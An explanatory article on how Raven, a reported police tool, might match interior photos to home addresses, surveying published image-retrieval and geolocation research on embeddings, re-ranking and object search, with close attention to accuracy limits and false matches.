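# How the Raven police tool matches interior photos to specific homes

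## What has been reported about Raven

Raven is a police tool for finding the building in which someone took a photograph. In October 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported that Raven compares an image of an interior with photos from property listings and gives an exact address. According to the site, one image is enough, even if it shows only part of the interior, such as a washing machine.

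Researchers use the term image geolocation for working out where a photograph was taken. Investigators particularly need it in cases of human trafficking and child sexual exploitation, where a picture may be the only lead to a victim. Many cameras write GPS coordinates into the image file, but messaging apps and social media typically strip them out, according to *Computer Vision for Multimedia Geolocation in Human Trafficking Investigation* (Bamigbade, Scanlon and Sheppard, 2024), a review of 123 articles. Investigators must then rely on what the picture shows. An outdoor photo may contain street signs, a skyline or a landmark. Matching an indoor photo to a specific home is hard because the photo often shows little beyond a wall, a floor and some furniture. *Plug to Place* (Aftab, Adams and Scanlon, 2025) adds that rooms share similar layouts, owners renovate often, and the lighting varies.

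### What one press report can establish

Everything here about Raven itself rests on a summary of that single press report.

A press report can establish that a tool exists and what people say it does, including what goes in, what comes out, and the examples they give. An error rate, however, has to be measured. To do that, a tester has to run a large number of photos with known addresses, include some from homes missing from the tool's collection, and count the wrong answers.

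Examples cannot replace that count. If a tool found the right address for one photo in ten, someone who tried it on ten unrelated photos would still have about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). One success, even a real one, is therefore compatible with a tool that nearly always works and with a tool that mostly fails. The calculation is not meant to explain how the washing machine came to be an example.

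The word "exact" means only that the answer is a street address rather than a neighbourhood, and that address can still be wrong.

### The vocabulary of image search

Comparing one photo with many stored photos is image search, and researchers mostly agree on the terms for it. The published systems below perform a task comparable to Raven's, but the reported facts do not show whether Raven works the same way internally.

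The *query image* is the photo whose location someone wants to find. The system compares it with the *gallery*, a collection of stored photos with known locations. With property listings, the known location would be the address of the advertised home. *DC-VLAQ* (Zhu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same terms for visual place recognition, the branch of the field that helps robots and vehicles recognise places they have already visited. It defines the task as finding the image in a gallery of N images that is most similar to the query image.

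A neural network first turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and is trained to produce similar lists for photos of the same place. The search then looks for the gallery embedding nearest to the query's. Comparing pixels directly would quickly fail, because taking one step to the left or switching on a lamp changes nearly all of them.

*Cosine similarity* is a common measure of how near two embeddings are. If each embedding is treated as an arrow, the cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For arrows of length 1, it is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Real embeddings are much longer, but in a two-entry example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) give 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, which is close to a perfect match, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6)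 give 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

The 0.96 is a cosine similarity score, not a 96% chance that the match is right. Yanko and Shavit (2026) point out in *KappaPlace* that cosine similarity reflects how near two embeddings are relative to others, and that nobody has calibrated it against how often matches are correct. Places that look alike, a change in the light or an object blocking the view can all produce a high score for the wrong place. *KappaPlace* therefore attaches a separate confidence estimate to each match.

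The search produces a ranked list, which some systems reorder with a slower second comparison called re-ranking. The usual measure of the list's quality is *top-k accuracy*, the share of query images for which the right place is among the first k results. The choice of k can change the score considerably. Zhu and colleagues collect results for Tokyo 24/7, a set of street photos that tests matching between day and night. In those results, NetVLAD, an influential 2016 method, has an accuracy of 60.6% at top-1, 68.9% at top-5 and 74.6% at top-10. A 2024 method, BoQ, reaches 98.1% at top-1 on the same photos, a large improvement for that kind of scene.

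Neither figure applies to homes. Both are for street views, and a result counts as "the right place" if it falls within a set distance, for which Yanko and Shavit give 25 metres as an example. That distance includes several front doors on a terraced street, and in a block of flats it may contain dozens of kitchens.

### Matching a photo and inferring a region

There are two broad ways to locate a picture, and the difference between them largely determines what one can expect from Raven. Aftab and colleagues distinguish them by whether a large and representative reference collection exists. If it does, a system can *match* the picture by searching the collection for the same place. If not, the system has to *infer* a location from clues in the picture, such as a landmark, the angle of the sun or the shape of a plug socket.

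In the matching arm of its comparison, *GeoRouter* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the stored coordinates of the top-ranked gallery photo as the location of the query image. This step requires no knowledge of geography. If the photo's record contains a street address instead, matching can return that address, which is correct provided that the two photos show the same home and the record is accurate. A comparison with property listings could therefore produce an address from a photo of a laundry room.

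Without such a record, inference can only narrow the search to places where the visible clues occur, and indoor clues tend to occur in many places. Plug sockets are a good example because each country sets its own standard. Aftab and colleagues trained a system to find sockets in photos and sort them into 12 types, then tested it on 44,630 pictures that travellers had taken in hotel rooms. With a strict confidence setting, it gave 1,212 readings, of which 1,167 (96%) matched a type used in the hotel's country. This is a generous test, because type C sockets are used in 65 countries and a type C reading counts as correct in any of them. Even the most informative socket in the study, a type used in only one country, narrows the search only to that country.

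General-purpose clues do not work much better indoors. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) tested GeoCLIP, a specialised model that outputs coordinates for a photo, on web images of 20 everyday subjects. The coordinates fell in the right country for 55% of road photos, but for only 20% of kitchens, 19% of toilets and 16% of living rooms. The study identified the right country by automated reading of the captions, so some of the labels may be wrong. Photos of valleys did worse than any of the rooms, at 11%, so being indoors does not fully explain the low scores. Still, GeoCLIP placed most kitchen photos in the wrong country, which is far from the accuracy needed to identify a specific house.

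Large language models that accept images have become the strongest tools for inferring location from many kinds of photo. In *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them, all since superseded. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a median error of 4.2 km on street scenes from around the world. Its median error was 150 km on pictures that Google Maps users had taken at American businesses and other places of interest, many of them indoors. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't show how much harder indoor photos are to locate. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used 525 ordinary outdoor photos with no famous landmarks. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.71% of them within 1 km of the true spot and 58.48% within 25 km. Even a guess known to be within 1 km leaves an area of just over three square kilometres to search, which in a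 city can hold thousands of homes.

As these models improve, they may sometimes be able to work out an address from a photo of a kitchen, for example from an envelope on the counter or a recognisable view from the window. Without a clue of that kind, a better model would not help. If ten thousand kitchens have the same units, tiles and washing machine, a photo that shows only those things does not contain enough information to single one out. A matching system also needs some detail that differs between homes, but it can link that detail to an address.

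The two approaches can also work together. *GeoSearch* (Le-Duc, Nguyen-Son and Dao, 2026) combines a gallery search and a reverse image search of the web with a language model that evaluates the results. A very precise answer from such a hybrid will still usually depend on a photo or web page that somebody had already linked to a place. When Jia and colleagues compared one matching system with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the matching system located more photos to within 1 km, while Gemini located more to within 25 km and 200 km. Each did better than the other on a substantial share of the photos at every distance.

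A drawback of matching is that it depends on the gallery. Bamigbade and colleagues note that it performs well when stored images overlap considerably with the query image, and Le-Duc and colleagues note that it degrades when similar locations are missing. The effect can be large. Jia and colleagues cite a result in which GeoRanker, a matching system, placed 32.94% of the photos in a standard test set within 1 km. Its gallery came from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that was also the source of the test photos. When Le-Duc and colleagues ran GeoRanker with a gallery from Mapillary, a collection of street-level images, the share fell to 5.20%.

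### What the reported facts leave open

Based on 404 Media's description, Raven is a matching system, or at least has one at its core, so the first thing to ask about is the gallery of images it compares photos against. Raven's makers and users may well be able to answer the questions that follow, but the reporting does not include the answers.

The number and age of the photos in the gallery both matter. A listing photo from eight years ago may show a kitchen that the owner has since torn out, which makes it a poor match for a recent query image. But if the query image is also eight years old, the old listing is the one that will match.

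The number of photos in the gallery doesn't show what share of homes it covers, since thirty photos of one flat add thirty images but only one home. A gallery built only from listings would omit any home that has never been listed online with interior photos, and homes that rarely come onto the open market probably appear less often than homes that change hands every few years.

"Compares" could mean a search by embeddings, a finer check of details, a person looking through candidates, or some mixture of these. Based on the reported facts, Raven may also infer a region first and search only the listings there.

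How often Raven is wrong depends partly on whether it can answer "no match". Britain's National Physical Laboratory explains in a test report on a face-search system (NPL, 2025) that such a search generally has two settings: how many top matches to return, and a threshold for how similar a stored image must be to count as a match. The threshold allows the search to return no match. Without one, the search returns its nearest candidates however poor they are, so a photo of a home that is not in the gallery still yields an address.

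A system that uses a threshold can miss a home that is in the gallery, or it can return a false match, presenting the wrong home as the right one. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. For face search, the US standards institute NIST (2019) defines both error rates as functions of the threshold and the number of people in the gallery; the miss rate also depends on how many candidates someone examines. Saying that a tool like Raven is "95% accurate" would therefore mean little without knowing the threshold, the number of homes in the gallery, and whether the test included any homes that were not in the gallery.

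## How image search turns a photo into a ranked list of places

404 Media described what Raven compares, but not how it compares them. Most published systems for recognising places work in two stages. First, a fast search compares the query image's embedding with every embedding in the gallery and returns the closest matches, perhaps a hundred photos. A slower comparison of individual details then reorders those photos. The tests described below took place on streets, in a shopping mall and in a forest, not in homes.

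### From photo to embedding

The system can do much of its work before anyone submits a query, by processing its gallery. A neural network divides each gallery photo into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. These lists, called *local features*, each describe one part of the picture, such as the corner of a worktop, and some of its surroundings. The system in *Region Matters* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides a photo of 322 by 322 pixels into 23 × 23 = 529 patches. The smaller version of its network computes 768 numbers for each patch, or about 406,000 per photo.

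Comparing photos at that level of detail would be slow, so the network pools the local features into a single embedding, which in this system has 8,448 numbers. The pooling method affects which details survive. Suppose one of the 768 numbers is high for patterned tiles, and in a picture of only four patches its values are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging them gives 0.3, which nearly hides the tile, while taking the maximum gives 0.9 and ignores the other patches. *Evaluation of Visual Place Recognition Methods for Image Pair Retrieval* (Haitz, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a common compromise, generalised mean pooling, which raises each value to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. With p = 3, the four values give 0.57. The network learns p during training.

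NetVLAD, the influential 2016 method, instead learns a set of reference features and adds up how the photo's local features differ from them. Zhu and colleagues use a version of the same idea, in which part k of the embedding is

v_k = Σ_j a_jk (z_j − q_k)

Here z_j is the j-th local feature, q_k is the k-th reference, and a_jk is a weight that grows with the similarity between the two. A patch whose feature matches its reference exactly adds nothing, because z_j − q_k is zero, so the embedding mostly records how a photo differs from typical ones. SALAD, a later method, adds a "dustbin" for patches that carry no useful information, which indoors would presumably include blank wall.

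Pooling treats the local features as an unordered set, so the embedding holds little information about where things are in the picture. Chen and colleagues see this as one reason embeddings confuse places that look alike, a problem called perceptual aliasing. Two kitchens with the same units and tiles arranged differently could have very similar embeddings.

What counts as similar depends on the training photos. Li, Deguchi and Murase (2025), in *CQVPR*, use a common training rule. It takes a query photo, a second photo of the same place and a photo of a different place, and computes a penalty:

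penalty = max(0, d_same + m − d_different)

Here, d_same and d_different are the distances from the query's embedding to the embeddings of a photo of the same place and a photo of a different place, and m is a safety margin. If d_same is 0.5, d_different is 0.6 and m is 0.2, the penalty is 0.1, and training adjusts the network slightly to reduce it. The penalty reaches zero once d_different is at least 0.2 greater than d_same.

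A network trained on street photos taken by day and by night learns to ignore darkness, but it doesn't learn to ignore a new sofa. To match photos of lived-in homes with estate agents' pictures, a developer would ideally train the network on pairs of photos of the same room, one taken while someone was living there and one taken by an estate agent.

### Ranking by cosine similarity

The query image goes through the same network as the gallery photos. The system then computes the cosine similarity between the query's embedding q and each gallery embedding r:

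cos(q, r) = (q · r) / (|q| × |r|)

Here q · r is the same multiply-and-add sum as for embeddings of length 1. Dividing by the two lengths makes the formula work for embeddings of any length. An embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose the query's embedding is (2, 1, 2), which has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and the gallery contains three rooms.

| Room | Embedding | Length | q · r | Cosine similarity |
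| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (4, 1, 8) | 9 | 8 + 1 + 16 = 25 | 25 / (3 × 9) = 0.93 |
| B | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| C | (6, 2, −3) | 7 | 12 + 2 − 6 = 8 | 8 / (3 × 7) = 0.38 |

Room A comes first, B is a close second and C is far behind. Without the division by length, B and C would have tied at 8, even though C's embedding points in a very different direction. Many systems avoid repeating the division by scaling every embedding to length 1 in advance. A single matrix multiplication then gives the similarity of every query to every gallery photo, as in *Beyond Appearance* (Matheson, McShanag and colleagues, 2026).

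Suppose the photo shows room B. The ranking is then wrong at top-1 but right at top-2. The top two scores, 0.93 and 0.89, are close, which is a hint that the first result may be wrong. *Through the Lens of Doubt* (Miller, Milford and colleagues, 2025) turns such patterns into measures of uncertainty, for example by calculating how far the best candidate stands out from the other candidates. These measures can show that the choice between A and B is doubtful, but they can't identify the correct room.

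To improve the ranking, the system needs information that the embeddings lack. *Visual Re-Ranking with Non-Visual Side Information* (Hanning, Flood and Larsson, 2025) criticises most re-ranking methods for reusing the embeddings from the first search, which adds little. Its method can use other data, such as the strength of nearby WiFi signals, which helps to separate similar offices on different floors. An investigator with a photo from a messaging app is unlikely to have WiFi readings, so the extra information usually has to come from the image details that pooling removed.

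### Matching points between two photos

The system compares details by going back to local features and trying to find the same physical points in both photos. A traditional method first picks out points that are easy to find again, such as the corner of a window frame. It then pairs a point in one photo with a point in the other if each is the other's closest match. Repeated patterns can produce wrong pairs because one bathroom tile looks almost identical to the next. A ratio test removes many of these pairs by rejecting a match when the second-best option is nearly as good.

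Newer matching methods are neural networks that take the whole picture into account. One of them, LoFTR, looks for matches across the entire image instead of picking out points first. This makes it better at handling repeated patterns and surfaces with little texture, both common indoors.

Some of the matches will still be wrong, so the system checks whether they fit together geometrically. If both photos show the same wall, one change of viewpoint should explain all the correct matches, while the wrong ones will mostly disagree with it and with each other. RANSAC, short for random sample consensus, finds that change of viewpoint by trial and error:

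1. Pick a few matches at random. For a flat surface, four are enough.
2. Calculate the change of viewpoint that would produce exactly those matches.
3. Count how many of the other matches agree with it to within a few pixels.
4. Repeat many times and keep the version with the most agreement.

The matches that agree with the winning version are the inliers. If half of all matches are correct, a random pick of four has about a 6% chance of containing only correct ones, and 100 tries will almost certainly include such a pick. If only a fifth are correct, the chance per pick falls to 0.16%, and 100 tries succeed only about 15% of the time. Photos with little overlap therefore give fewer correct matches and make those matches harder to find.

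The rule for flat surfaces, called a homography, holds only if the scene is flat or the camera turns without moving, as Matheson and colleagues note. They found no valid homography for a third of the forest photo pairs they compared. In a room, a homography might fit a tiled wall but not the table in front of it. For scenes with depth, systems use a looser rule, which requires each point in one photo to lie on a particular line in the other.

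Two photos that pass either check contain the same arrangement of points. This is good evidence that they show the same place only if the arrangement is rare. Photos of different homes can pass if they show the same model of washing machine, or kitchens that a developer fitted identically in two flats. *Breaking Déjà Vu* (Waheed, Milford and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that repeated structures can give geometrically consistent matches between different locations. Some systems therefore add a classifier trained to judge whether two images show the same place, an option that *UniLoop* (2026) builds on.

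Image search uses a shortlist because checking every photo in detail would take too long. Waheed and colleagues report that checking a query's top match takes 0.08 seconds with SuperPoint, a widely used neural network for finding and describing points. At that speed, checking 100 candidates takes eight seconds, while checking a gallery of a million photos would take about 22 hours. A longer shortlist takes more time to check but is more likely to include the right photo, which re-ranking can't recover if the first search leaves it out. Chen and colleagues vary the length between 30 and 100 photos according to the similarity scores.

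### When re-ranking helps and when it does harm

In *To Match or Not to Match*, Sferrazza, Berton and colleagues (2025) tested on ten datasets whether this second stage improves the results, as researchers had assumed for years. For each query, they retrieved the top 100 candidates with MegaLoc, a strong embedding model whose training photos include indoor scans as well as streets. They then reordered the candidates by number of inliers, using each of 18 matching methods in turn. Nine datasets show city streets. The tenth, Baidu, has about 3,000 queries and 5,000 gallery photos from a shopping mall.

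The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent, with a tolerance of 25 metres. The last column shows how often the right place was among the 100 candidates, which is the highest accuracy re-ranking could achieve.

| Test set | Embeddings alone | Re-ranked with LoFTR | Best of the 18 methods | Right place in top 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping mall (Baidu) | 87.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 99.9 |
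| San Francisco, blocked views | 51.3 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 92.1 |
| San Francisco, night | 52.8 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 85.0 |
| San Francisco, smartphone photos | 94.8 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 99.0 |
| San Francisco, Flickr photos | 95.3 | 93.7 | 94.4 | 99.0 |
| Tokyo, day and night | 96.5 | 96.5 | 98.4 | 99.7 |
| Oxford, sun | 96.5 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 99.9 |
| Oxford, night | 95.1 | 91.0 | 92.6 | 99.6 |
| San Francisco and Copenhagen (MSLS) | 91.0 | 85.4 | 87.5 | 97.6 |
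| Pittsburgh | 94.1 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 99.6 |

On the mall set, LoFTR cut the share of wrong first answers from 12.3% to 5.2%. Fifteen of the 18 methods improved on the embeddings there, so the gain does not depend on a single method. But on five of the nine street sets, every method made the results worse. Averaged over all ten sets, LoFTR raised the share of correct first answers only from 85.5% to 85.7%.

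Re-ranking helped most where the embeddings did badly. If 19 out of 20 first answers are already right, a second stage can correct only one and might replace any of the other 19 with a wrong answer. In an example from Sferrazza and colleagues, MegaLoc had put the right photo first and a wrong one second. The matching method SuperGlue, followed by RANSAC, then found 7 inliers between the query and the right photo but 26 between the query and the wrong one, so sorting by inliers moved the wrong photo to the top. The number of inliers depends on how much the two views overlap and how much texture they share, so a photo of the right place can rank below a photo of a similar place taken from an angle closer to the query's.

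The mall is the closest of the ten to a search of homes, and its result is encouraging for indoor matching, but the two tasks are still quite different. A match within 25 metres counted as correct, even if it showed the wrong shop. All the gallery photos came from one mall, and the right place was among the top 100 for nearly every query. That would be much harder with a gallery covering the homes of a whole city. Shops are also designed to look different from each other, unlike the flats in a new block.

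Results from 2026 suggest that the way systems combine the two stages causes some of the harm. Sorting by inliers alone throws away the similarity score from the first search. Chen and colleagues add the two together:

final score = 1000 × cosine similarity + matching score

In the matching score, each pair of matched points counts for at most 1, and for less if the network rates that part of the picture as unreliable. Points on a car parked in front of a building, for example, should count for little. In the three-room example, A leads B by 0.037 in cosine similarity, so B would need a matching score at least 37 points higher to overtake it, and a handful of extra matches could no longer overturn A's lead.

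With this formula, re-ranking improved top-1 accuracy on all seven street and railway sets that Chen and colleagues tested. On MSLS, accuracy rose from 93.2% to 94.1%, whereas re-ranking in their previous system had lowered it from 92.8% to 90.1%. They also changed the training and the weighting of matches, so the formula may not account for all of the improvement. Some of the gains are also small. The rise from 96.8% to 98.1% on the Tokyo set amounts to four of its 315 query photos. Even so, the results show that re-ranking doesn't have to lower accuracy on streets where the embeddings already do well.

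### Inlier counts as a measure of confidence

Based on their results, Sferrazza and colleagues instead propose counting the inliers between the query and the top candidate before deciding whether to re-rank. The system keeps the answer if there are many inliers, and treats it as doubtful and re-ranks only if there are few.

For this to work, correct answers need to have more inliers than wrong ones. To test that, Sferrazza and colleagues sorted the answers by inlier count and gradually lowered the threshold for accepting them. At each threshold they calculated precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of all correct answers that are accepted. The area under the precision-recall curve is 100% if every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. In the mall, SuperGlue's inlier counts scored 97.4%, compared with 94.0% for the distance between embeddings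 and 88.0% for random numbers. On the San Francisco photos with blocked views, LoFTR's counts scored 84.5%, compared with 77.5% for distance and 45.9% for random numbers. On the easier street sets, the difference nearly disappeared.

Even a high inlier count doesn't guarantee a correct match. Sferrazza and colleagues also examined the wrong answer with the most inliers in each dataset. In several cases, including the one from the mall, the two photos seemed to show the same spot, but their recorded positions were too far apart to count as correct. They suspect that many of the recorded positions are wrong, but note that different places can look almost identical, especially indoors. With property listings, an apparent error could likewise come from a wrong address in the record or from two homes that look the same.

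Counting inliers requires the slow comparison, even if only for one candidate. Yanko and Shavit offer a faster confidence score. Their network estimates how reliable each photo's embedding is and multiplies the two estimates by the cosine similarity. For correct pairs of photos, the score tends to rise with the number of inliers. But the plain distance between embeddings tracks the inlier count almost as well. On Pittsburgh photos, the correlation was 0.568 for the score and 0.550 for the distance. The score is therefore not much of a replacement for comparing the photos in detail.

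Waheed and colleagues raise a more serious challenge, arguing that the area under the curve makes methods of this kind look better than they are. If 92% of a system's first answers are correct, a check that accepts every answer scores about 92% while catching no errors. The curve also covers many thresholds, but a system in use has only one. They therefore fixed a threshold for each method and counted the wrong matches it accepted on six sets of street and railway photos.

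For point matching with SuperPoint, the result depended heavily on the threshold. A threshold chosen with knowledge of the right answers, to balance precision against the share of queries answered, accepted between 57% and 100% of the wrong matches, depending on the dataset. A stricter threshold accepted at most 1%, but the system then answered no more than 30% of the queries in any dataset. Inlier counts therefore help separate right matches from wrong ones, but a threshold that works in one place may fail in another. The stricter threshold would be safer for a tool that gives police an address, though it would leave most photos without an answer.

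Waheed and colleagues got better results when they showed both photos to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text. They told it to assume the places were different unless it found strong evidence of a match. Gemini 3 Flash accepted between 12% and 59% of the wrong matches while accepting an answer for 55% to 95% of the queries. It took about seven seconds per query. Conventional checks had also accepted nearly all the wrong matches that the vision-language models accepted, so agreement between the two kinds of check is weaker evidence than it may seem.

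Matheson and colleagues tested selective re-ranking on forest paths, where one stretch looks much like another. They re-ranked only the 52 most doubtful of 271 queries, which they chose using similarity scores and the order of the photos along the path. They did not use inlier counts, so the study did not test those as a measure of doubt. Point matching corrected nine errors and spoiled two right answers, which raised top-1 accuracy from 87.5% to 90.0%. With so few changes, the improvement could be chance (p = 0.065). GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer vision-language model than those in the street tests, corrected seven errors and spoiled four right answers.

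The shortlist was the main obstacle. MegaLoc had made 34 errors, 30 of them among the 52 doubtful queries. Each query's shortlist held at most ten photos, all with a cosine similarity within about 0.025 of the best. Room B in the example above, 0.037 behind, would have been left out. For half of those 30 errors, the right photo had also been left out, so even a perfect second stage could have raised accuracy only to 93.0%. Always taking the top ten would have raised that limit to 95.2%.

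## Matching a room from a single object or part of a picture

A photo of a washing machine, 404 Media's example, may help identify a home, depending on what it has in common with the listing photo. The machine alone looks like a poor clue to an address, because factories make thousands of identical ones.

### Kind, model, machine and room

Suppose a system pairs a photo of a washing machine with a listing photo of a utility room. The weakest finding would be that both show a washing machine, which rules out very few homes. A stronger one would be that both show the same model, with the same door, dial and detergent drawer in the same places. Police need the much stronger finding that both photos show the same physical machine in the same room.

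Forensic examiners similarly distinguish class characteristics, such as a car's make and model, from individualising ones, such as a broken tail light or a dented bumper (Meiklejohn, Wong and colleagues, 2026, *Global interlaboratory study*). On a new washing machine, nearly everything visible from the front is a class characteristic. A scratch beside the door, a half-removed sticker or a legible serial number could single out one unit, but a listing photo will almost never show a legible serial number.

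Training in image comparison may not help much when there are few distinguishing marks. Meiklejohn and colleagues asked forensic practitioners and laypeople whether pairs of photos showed the same face, the same hand or the same piece of clothing. The practitioners were significantly more accurate on faces and hands, but the researchers reported no such advantage on clothing. Thirteen of the 20 clothing pairs showed plain garments, which presumably had few details to compare. Only 38 practitioners took part across all three categories, so the study could also have missed a real advantage.

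AI models can often tell similar products apart. *Same or Not?* (Marsili, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested them on pairs of similar-looking household objects, such as two vacuum cleaners with the same colour and brand name but different handles and dustbins. GPT-4o judged 92.2% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 71.2% of the time when counting how many of three photos showed the same object as a reference photo. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and newer models probably do better. But the photos came from Amazon reviews, where customers photograph their own copies of a product, so "the same object" can mean the same product model rather than the same unit. Two unmarked units of one product model would look the same to any system.

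Recognising the individual washing machine would not establish the address either, because people sell washing machines second-hand or take them along when they move. The tiles, pipes, socket and window position stay behind, so they are better evidence of the room.

A combination of ordinary features can be rare. Suppose one home in 200 has this model of machine, one in 100 has these tiles, and one in 50 has its pipes and socket in this arrangement. If the three features occurred independently, only one home in a million would have them all. But they often occur together. A developer who fits out 80 flats from one plan gives them all the same tiles and pipes, and perhaps the same machine. Only later changes, such as a cracked tile or a badly drilled hole, would distinguish one flat's utility room from the next.

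### What a test of object search measures

*ILIAS* (Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tests how well image search finds particular objects in a very large collection of photos. It covers 1,000 objects, with 1,232 query images, mostly on plain backgrounds, and 4,715 gallery photos of the same objects in harder conditions, such as in clutter, partly hidden or small in the frame. The gallery also contains about 100 million Flickr photos as distractors, which are images that do not show the object sought. The team could not check that many photos by hand for the objects, so they took the distractors from a collection compiled in 2014 and chose objects that had not appeared in public before then.

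The test uses *mean average precision* (mAP), a score from 0 to 100% that is higher when all the correct photos rank near the top of the results. If a query has two correct photos and the search ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first photo and 2/4 at the second, which average 75%. If the second photo falls outside the top 1,000, it counts as zero and the average drops to 50%. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all queries.

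In the 2025 paper, the best result for a search with one embedding per photo was 31.3%. It came from SigLIP2, a model trained to match images with captions, plus an extra layer the team trained to adapt its embeddings to this kind of search. Without that layer, SigLIP2 scored 20.8%. A standard model from about ten years earlier scored 1.3%.

An investigator needs only one correct photo, but mAP is also lower when a search misses the others, so a score of 31.3% does not mean that fewer than a third of the searches succeeded. DINOv3-L, a newer embedding model, has an mAP of 26.5% on ILIAS, yet it ranks a correct photo first for 55.0% of the queries.

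Two design choices in ILIAS affect what these figures imply for a washing machine. The first is that all indistinguishable objects count as one class, so if the query shows a washing machine, finding a gallery photo of another unit that looks exactly the same is a success. *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (Psomas, Retsinas and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule in a different test. The rule is sensible for judging image search, since no system can detect a difference that isn't visible. In an address search, however, it would count a photo of the wrong home as correct whenever that home had an identical machine, so a system could score 100% and still send police to the wrong address.

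The collectors also looked for objects with unusual shapes, colours or textures. They avoided smartphones that look like plain black screens and rejected a newly bought cutlery holder because its design was too generic. They would probably have rejected a plain white washing machine too. The scores are therefore weak evidence about ordinary appliances, which are likely to be harder to find. But the team deliberately chose difficult gallery photos, so a distinctive object in a clear listing photo might be easier to find than the scores suggest.

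Models such as SigLIP2 can also search with a written description instead of a photo. With detailed descriptions of the objects, SigLIP2 scored 19.8%, almost as high as the 20.8% it scored with photos and no extra layer. This may be because its embeddings mostly record features that people can put into words, such as "white front-loader with a chrome door ring", and few of the small marks that would identify a single unit. But the two kinds of search did well on different objects, so photos seem to add some information.

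### How much of the frame the object fills

A close-up of a washing machine also differs from a listing photo of the same room in how much of the picture the machine fills. A standard machine is about 60 cm wide and 85 cm high, so its front covers roughly half a square metre. It fills less than 6% of a photo that shows 3.5 by 2.6 metres of the room, but may fill nearly all of the close-up.

Meivar, Kedem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resolution*, measured how this difference affects a search. They rendered 3,021 computer models of objects at five camera distances, from the same angle and against the same grey background. They then tested twelve embedding models by using a picture from one distance to search for the same object at another. All twelve did worse as the gap between the distances grew. At the largest gap, where the object's area differed by a factor of 11, the best model ranked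 the right picture first in only 12.6% of searches.

When a camera moves back, the object covers fewer pixels, so it loses detail, and it also fills a smaller share of the frame. To separate the two effects, Meivar and colleagues cropped the close and distant pictures to the object and enlarged the crops to the same size. The object then filled the frame in both, but was still blurrier in the distant one. With DINOv3-L and one gallery picture of each object, cropping reduced the share of wrong first answers from 21.5% to 4.0%. Meivar and colleagues attribute the remaining errors, 19% of the original number, to lost resolution and the other 81% to the mismatch in how much of the frame the object filled.

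The mismatch explained at least 80% of the errors for nine of the twelve models. One exception was SigLIP-2, a close relative of the model that scored 31.3% on ILIAS. Lost resolution accounted for 56% of its errors, so a sharper picture could help it a lot. Lost resolution also accounted for 40% of the errors for CLIP, which also learned from images and captions, and 83% for a model designed for 3D reconstruction.

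The cropping test does not separate the two effects perfectly, because enlarging a crop also changes the pixels that the network receives. Meivar and colleagues ran a second test in which the object's pixels stayed the same. They cut out each object at a fixed size, at most 256 pixels on its longest side, and pasted it onto grey squares of increasing size. DINOv3-L's embeddings still changed, so part of the embedding evidently reflects how the picture is framed. The average cosine similarity to the picture with the smallest square was 0.96 when the square had four times the area, 0.87 at 16 times and 0.77 at 36 times.

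A size mismatch can push the right photo down the ranking because it doesn't lower all scores equally. In a real gallery, some photos will show a different washing machine at about the same size as in the query image. Their scores don't fall, so they can rank above the right one.

Every model in the study found wide views from close-ups more reliably than close-ups from wide views. Meivar and colleagues measured this by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the right picture, which gives 1 if it always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. DINOv3-L scored 0.715 with close-up queries and 0.668 with wide ones. The difference ranged from 0.020 for SigLIP-2 to 0.153 for another model. This helps someone searching with a close-up, since listing photos mostly show whole rooms.

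But a large mismatch is still a serious problem, even in the easier direction. In 93% of ILIAS queries, the object fills more of the query image than of the gallery photos. When its share of the frame was up to three times as large in the query, DINOv3-L ranked a correct photo first for 62.8% of queries. This fell to 52.3% when the share was three to ten times as large, and to 23.2% when it was more than ten times as large. The washing machine in the example differs by a factor of about 18, so it falls in the hardest group. The groups probably also differ in clutter and viewing angle, so size may not explain the whole decline.

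### Searching with crops

One remedy is to change the query so that it partly resembles a wide view. Meivar and colleagues did this by shrinking the object onto a grey canvas at several sizes and averaging the resulting embeddings. The better of their two versions, in which the network ignored the grey area, raised the mAP of DINOv3-L on ILIAS from 26.5% to 29.2%. In the hardest group, the share of correct first answers rose only from 23.2% to 25.6%.

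Searching parts of each gallery photo separately helps more. *Patch-wise Retrieval* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) divides each photo into 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 grids and compares the query with every piece as well as with the whole photo. That makes 14 embeddings per photo, and the best match among them determines the photo's rank. The washing machine, which fills less than 6% of the whole photo, would fill about half of one piece in the 3 × 3 grid if no grid line cut through it. With the embedding model DINOv2, this method raised the mAP on the ILIAS objects from 40.6% to 57.5%. Those figures are higher than the others here because Choi and colleagues left out the 100 million distractors.

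Meivar and colleagues also added a re-ranking step. An object detector marked up to 50 regions in each of the top 1,000 candidates, and DINOv3-L compared the query with a crop of each region. Re-ranking raised the mAP to 42.0% and the share of queries with a correct photo in first place from 55.0% to 76.0%. The crops require about 31 extra embeddings per gallery photo, although the system has to compute them only once.

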